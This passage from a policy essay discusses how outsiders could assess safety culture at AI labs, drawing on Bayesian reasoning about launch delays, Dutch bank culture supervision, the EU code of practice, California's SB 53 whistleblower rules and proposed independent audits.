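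Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to have firm or weak norms, and the lab then delays a profitable model because it failed a safety test. If 60% of labs with firm norms would do this, and 20% of labs with weak norms, the delay is three times as likely at a lab with firm norms. The odds that the lab has firm norms therefore rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Now suppose each lab had an embarrassing incident a month earlier, and fear of another leads half of those that would have launched to delay instead. The share that delays rises from 60% to 80% among labs with firm norms (60% plus half of the other 40%) and from 20% to 60% among labs with weak norms (20% plus half of the other 80%). The ratio of the two shares falls from 3 to 1.33.

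| What the lab does | Chance if norms are firm | Chance if norms are weak | Probability that norms are firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its values | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Delays, with no publicity motive | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Delays soon after a scandal | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Launches anyway, with no publicity motive | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Launches anyway, soon after a scandal | 20% | 40% | 33% |

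In this example, the scandal makes a delay much weaker evidence of firm norms, but launching anyway counts against the lab just as much as before.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closest to the third row, because it came soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. Even KLVI, a local radio station in Texas, covered it in *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Publicity can also prompt openness. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, but it did so after the press revealed how severely the policy restricted criticism by former staff.

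Delays that a lab never meant to publicize would be better evidence of its culture than delays it announced. Outsiders rarely hear about the unpublicized ones, so an inspector should ask for a list of every failed safety test and what the lab did next.

The assessor should also record how much the lab gave up by delaying. In the engineers' game, a habit of reporting could persist when the bonus for silence was 0.8 but not when it was 1.2. Similarly, a lab that gives up two weeks of sales might still refuse to let a rival take the lead. Repeated delays add evidence, but less than the formula suggests. Three delays, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the probability to 96% if they were independent. If the same cautious executive ordered all three, they may be better evidence about that person than about the lab.

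### Psychologists in the boardroom

Auditors already have ways to separate culture from structure. The Financial Reporting Council's *Directors Corporate Culture and the Role of Boards Leeds Building Society* describes an internal audit at a British mortgage lender. The auditors divided what they checked into "enablers" (processes), "drivers" (incentives such as pay and hiring) and "belief". Ordinary audit tests covered most of the first two. The auditors held structured interviews and focus groups to learn what staff believed.

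Bank regulators have tried several ways to assess culture. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* mentions industry-wide surveys in Britain and compulsory self-assessments in Australia. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, went further and sent psychologists to watch boards at work. According to its *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, the bank began this programme in 2010 because the financial crisis had convinced it that figures were not enough.

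*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how an examination works. The supervisors read internal documents and choose one important decision to study, such as an acquisition. Board members assess themselves in a survey and then give individual interviews, which the central bank considers the core of its method. The supervisors also watch a board meeting and survey employees at all levels. Colleagues who took no part in the examination challenge the supervisors' conclusions, and the supervisors then confront the board with what they found. By 2015 the central bank had done this 54 times, at 20 banks and 34 other institutions.

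Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including supervisors, bankers and consultants. The interviewees disagreed about whether a board can hide its usual behavior from supervisors who observe its meetings. One banker said the directors forgot about the observers after five minutes. Another said his board settled its disagreements before the meeting, in case the supervisors took them for a sign of trouble. Some interviewees also complained that the supervisors concentrated on people at the top of the bank and learned little about everyone else.

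A lawyer who advised many boards thought they had improved, but mainly because directors believed a bad report could cost them their jobs. The central bank separately tests whether directors are fit for their posts, but its staff denied that the culture examinations were directly linked to that test. If the lawyer is right, the culture programme worked partly through a threat that directors had imagined. Conley and colleagues concluded that the programme had no proven tangible effect and might not work outside the Netherlands.

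De Nederlandsche Bank's own review, *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), is more positive. It looked back at 19 banks and found better decision-making and more attention to behaviour. But the review had no comparison group, and the central bank had usually examined a bank because something there worried it. Banks chosen at a bad moment tend to look better later even if the examination does nothing.

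Its findings about particular banks are more useful to someone assessing an AI lab. About half of the banks had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and at those banks the board heard even less criticism from its risk staff. An assessor should therefore give a lab little credit for rating itself highly. At another bank, risk management was high on the agenda, but senior managers paid close attention only to commercial successes. Nobody at the top mentioned the deals the bank turned down as too risky, so employees concluded that sales mattered more. Staff at an AI lab could draw a similar conclusion if the lab celebrates every launch and never mentions a cancelled one.

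### What the law asks of AI developers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of models that pose systemic risks to promote a "healthy risk culture". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin to enforce the rules.

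The code lists examples of what a healthy risk culture might involve. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about risk. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. They use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. It doesn't retaliate against people who take reasonable concerns to the authorities. These are sensible things to look for, but they are only examples, and the code sets no pass mark for the surveys.

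The same part of the code also covers structure. Under it, companies should assign a senior manager with no responsibility for research or products to monitor the risks, and should give their risk staff enough money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team had complained about a shortage of computing power.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September, is narrower but binding. According to the text on FindLaw, it bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

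If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule changes incentives directly and may also change what employees expect to happen to colleagues who speak up.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps. The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and it's unclear how many that includes. Contractors get no protection, although labs often hire them to test models. A reportable risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can fine a lab at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue for damages.

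But any employee can report a violation of the law itself, and the law prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that a lab's safety framework doesn't describe what its teams do can therefore tell the state attorney general. This gives outsiders a way to learn about informal practice if an employee is willing to report it.

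### Proposals to look inside the labs

Much current assessment of AI labs relies on published documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, some of them about risk culture. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. The researchers acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents, so a low score shows that a lab has promised little but doesn't show how its staff behave.

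*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information. They would check whether a lab's staff look for hidden faults before an incident exposes them, as well as whether the lab has safety policies. According to a summary of the paper, the audits would cover how a lab uses its models internally and makes safety decisions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which visits nuclear sites to assess their safety culture.

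In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would license independent organizations to check whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) compares these organizations to financial auditors, which is a little worrying because Wells Fargo's own auditors rated the culture of its branches "Strong" while staff were faking accounts.

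It will be hard to tell whether any of these assessments predicts accidents. Across the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and the strongest correlation for the overall culture score in the survey of 63 nuclear sites was 0.45. Comparing teams within labs, or the same team from year to year, would give researchers more observations.

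### Can a lab game the assessment?

Surveys are probably the easiest method to game. Managers can hint at the answers they want, and employees who own shares may not want a bad result to reach investors. An outside body should therefore run the survey and keep individual answers from managers. It should also ask about specific events, such as whether someone has seen a failed test left out of a report in the past year, because an inspector can compare the answers with the lab's records.

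Interviews and surveys of a lab's staff have limits. Some Boeing employees told the FAA's expert panel that company lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. Safety teams are also small, so respondents are easier to identify and differences between teams are harder to distinguish from chance. If 16 of 20 people on one team say they feel free to object, and only 10 of 20 on another, the gap is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

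Hopkins and Silbey would object more fundamentally that talk of culture distracts from changes in power and pay. Even Steven Maijoor, chair of supervision at the central bank that pioneered culture supervision, has some sympathy with this view. He says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he is careful not to focus too much on culture, because "governance affects behaviors". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, also warns against treating safety culture as a tool that a company can install, but it still recommends cultural practices, such as involving habitual critics who dwell on the worst case.

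Assessors can meet this objection by not letting good culture scores make up for structural failings. If nobody at a lab can stop a launch without the chief executive's agreement, the assessor should say so, however happy the staff are. When the assessor finds a bad habit, the first recommendation should usually be a structural change. For example, if people are afraid to report problems to their managers, someone other than those managers should investigate the reports.

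Structural checks can also miss how an organization works in practice. An organization chart wouldn't have revealed that some Boeing engineers still reported to their old supervisors. A sceptic could reply that auditors only need to examine how people use their authority as well as who has it, for example by counting how often leaders overrode a safety team or how often a team withdrew an objection after meeting with executives. That would catch a lot of informal practice, but not the warnings that people decided weren't worth giving. To learn about those, an assessor has to talk to the staff, preferably including some who have left.
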